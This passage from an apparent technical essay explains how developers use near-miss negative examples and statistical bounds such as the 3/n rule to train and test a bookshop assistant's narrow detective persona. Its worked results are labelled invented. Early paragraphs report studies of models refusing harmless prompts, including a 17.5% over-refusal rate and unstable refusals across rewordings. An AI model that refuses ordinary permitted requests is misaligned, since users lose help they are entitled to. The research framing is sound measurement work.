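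They selected hard positives but not hard near misses. Their method even discarded the hardest near misses, because it kept a harmless prompt only if the model answered it at least once in four tries. This removed about 9% of the harmless prompts. The 8B model's overall refusal rate on harmless prompts was 17.5%, so the discarded prompts accounted for roughly half of its refusals. Those prompts would be natural candidates for correction, but the answers would have to come from another source.

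We also can't infer from a failure on one wording how the model responds to others. Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, started with 2,000 prompts that resemble harmful ones, generated five rewordings of each, and kept the rewordings that passed checks for similar meaning and low risk. They compared every refused prompt with the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. Their *confusion rate* is the share of refusals that score at least 0.75 on an index of how differently the model processes the refused and accepted prompts.

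Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused almost the same share of prompts, 4.65% and 4.66%, but their confusion rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. The cutoff accounts for part of that hundredfold difference, since the average index values were much closer, at 0.737 for Mistral and 0.670 for Qwen. The index also doesn't directly count how often a rewording changes the decision, and the similar accepted prompts may not be rewordings of the refused one. The study supports testing several wordings of each failure, but it doesn't reliably measure how often refusals flip.

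For the same reason, a developer should keep all rewordings of a prompt together, either in the training data or in the final test. Otherwise the model can pass the test because it saw nearly the same prompts in training.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model leaks on a share $p$ of prompts. The chance of seeing no leaks in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the leak rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

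$$(1-p)^n=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With 400 clean prompts, the bound is 0.75%, so the test is compatible with up to 7,500 leaks per million prompts. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a developer needs 29,956 clean prompts to show a rate below 1 in 10,000. One leak in 400 prompts raises the bound to about 1.2%.

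Comparing two models takes more prompts than bounding the failure rate of one. Kaur estimates that detecting a drop in failure rate from 1% to 0.5% with 80% probability takes about 3,679 prompts per model. When leaks are this rare, a test of 400 prompts therefore can't reliably show that one set of negatives worked twice as well as another.

The formula assumes the prompts are independent. If a test has 40 groups of 10 similar prompts and the results within each group have a correlation of 0.1, Kaur's correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9. The 400 prompts then count as about 210, and the bound rises to roughly 1.4%. Sampling five answers to each of 400 prompts doesn't give 2,000 independent tests either.

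The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user messages. On a measure of text similarity, the harmful prompts scored 0.18 with each other but 0.057 with the real messages. However clever the other test prompts are, a developer who wants to measure leaks in ordinary use also needs a random sample of ordinary use.

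But such a sample can hide leaks near the boundary, just as a pooled false activation rate can. If a test has 380 ordinary prompts and 20 near misses, a model that leaks on 10% of near misses and nothing else has a 12% chance of showing no leaks. Even a clean result on 20 near misses only shows that the leak rate for such prompts is below about 14%. Near misses therefore need their own test, with enough prompts for a useful bound. Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes applying the 3/n rule separately to age and gender groups.

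Requiring a perfect score can also reject good models. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of clean trials needed for a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ as $\log(0.05)/\log(1-\varepsilon)$, rounded up. For a tolerance of 1%, that is 299 trials. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, would pass only about 22% of the time.

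Repeating the test until the model passes makes a false pass more likely. A model whose leak rate is exactly at the bound has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a 23% chance of passing at least one of five. Training on the failures from a test also makes that test too easy, so the developer needs new prompts for the next attempt.

### What negatives cost

Collecting and using negatives has four main costs:

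- Writing and checking examples takes time. In the experiment by Wallace and colleagues, examples meant to fool a model cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, and the researchers discarded 37% of them after checking, compared with 30% of the ordinary ones. Gupta and colleagues generated 320,000 answers per model to find about 2,400 usable harmful prompts.
- Negatives add training computation, but retraining after every round usually adds much more.
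- The behavior can become weaker in its intended context. Adding near misses raised the rate of harmful answers by 2 to 6 percentage points in the experiment by Gupta and colleagues.
- The model can lose coherence or learn less. Random answers from another model made a 7B model less coherent in the mixing experiments described earlier. In *ReSI*, one of the four models fell from 71.2% to 66.2% on a difficult science test, even though it met the conditions for accepting an update.

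### A budget for 6,000 positives

Suppose an online bookshop wants its assistant to talk like a fictional detective when a customer asks for a crime novel recommendation, and to answer normally otherwise. The bookshop has 6,000 positive examples. The near misses are requests for books in other genres, other questions about crime novels (such as when an order will arrive), and messages about real crime, such as a stolen parcel.

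| Item | Number | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Generic negatives, answered by the original model | 300 | Evidence: 5% greatly reduced leakage in one set of experiments, but not everywhere |
| Near misses at the start | 240, or 80 of each kind | Evidence for the rough size: 248 helped with over-refusal. The even split is an assumption |
| Near misses added per round | 120 | Assumption |
| Maximum number of rounds | 3 | Evidence from *ReSI* and *LoopTool*, which studied other tasks |
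| Probe prompts per round | 1,200, or 400 of each kind | Assumption |
| Final test: ordinary messages | 3,000 | Calculated from the 3/n rule. The 0.1% limit is an assumption |
| Final test: near misses | 1,200, or 400 of each kind | Calculated from the 3/n rule. The 0.75% limit is an assumption |
| Final test: other questions with cues from the positives | 400 | Evidence that such cues hide failures. The 0.75% limit is an assumption |
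| Final test: crime novel recommendations | 400 | Assumption: the rate may fall by at most 3 percentage points |

The shop can vary how close the near misses are to the positives by adapting the prompt that Xue and colleagues used to generate closer and looser rewordings. A person should check the results, since using a rewrite that still asks for a crime novel as a counterexample would teach the model to withhold the behavior where the shop wants it.

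The results in the rest of this example are invented. The shop first trains on the positives alone. The model uses the detective voice in 96% of crime novel recommendations, but also on 420 of the 1,200 probe prompts. After the shop adds the 300 generic negatives and 240 near misses to the training data, the model uses the voice on 84 of the same prompts, mostly those about stolen parcels.

The shop then adds 120 near misses. Half are failures with corrected answers, and half are new prompts that it chose without looking at the failures, to keep the coverage broad. After retraining, the model leaks on 15 of 1,200 new probe prompts. The shop adds another 120 near misses, made up of those 15, several rewordings of each and some new ones. The next model doesn't leak on any of 1,200 fresh prompts, so the shop moves on to the final test.

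The training data now contain 780 negatives, which make up 11.5% of the mixture and have an implicit weight of 0.13 relative to the positives. They make a training run about 13% longer if all the examples have similar lengths. But the shop has trained four models, which together took about 4.3 times as much computation as one run on the positives alone.

Under the stopping rule, the model passes if it never uses the detective voice in the 3,000 ordinary messages, the 1,200 near misses or the 400 questions with cues, and still uses it in at least 93% of crime novel recommendations. Its answers must also remain as coherent and accurate as before, within limits that the shop sets in advance. A pass would be evidence that the leak rate is below 0.1% for ordinary messages and below 0.75% for each kind of near miss. With a million ordinary messages a year, there could still be up to 1,000 leaks.

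If the model fails, the shop can add the failures to the training data and try again with a new test. It stops after three rounds of additions, or sooner if a round doesn't reduce leakage or weakens the detective voice too much. It then has to change something else, such as giving the detective its own system prompt.

This rule is strict enough that a model that leaks on 0.1% of each kind of near miss would pass all three near-miss tests only 30% of the time. The shop could instead allow one leak per kind and use about 630 prompts for each, which gives the same 0.75% bound. That model would then pass each test 87% of the time instead of 67%.

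Most of the near misses in this budget go toward measurement. The shop trains on 480, uses 3,600 as probes, and uses 1,200 in the final test. The measurement prompts take less work each because nobody has to write correct answers for them, except for the failures that go back into training.
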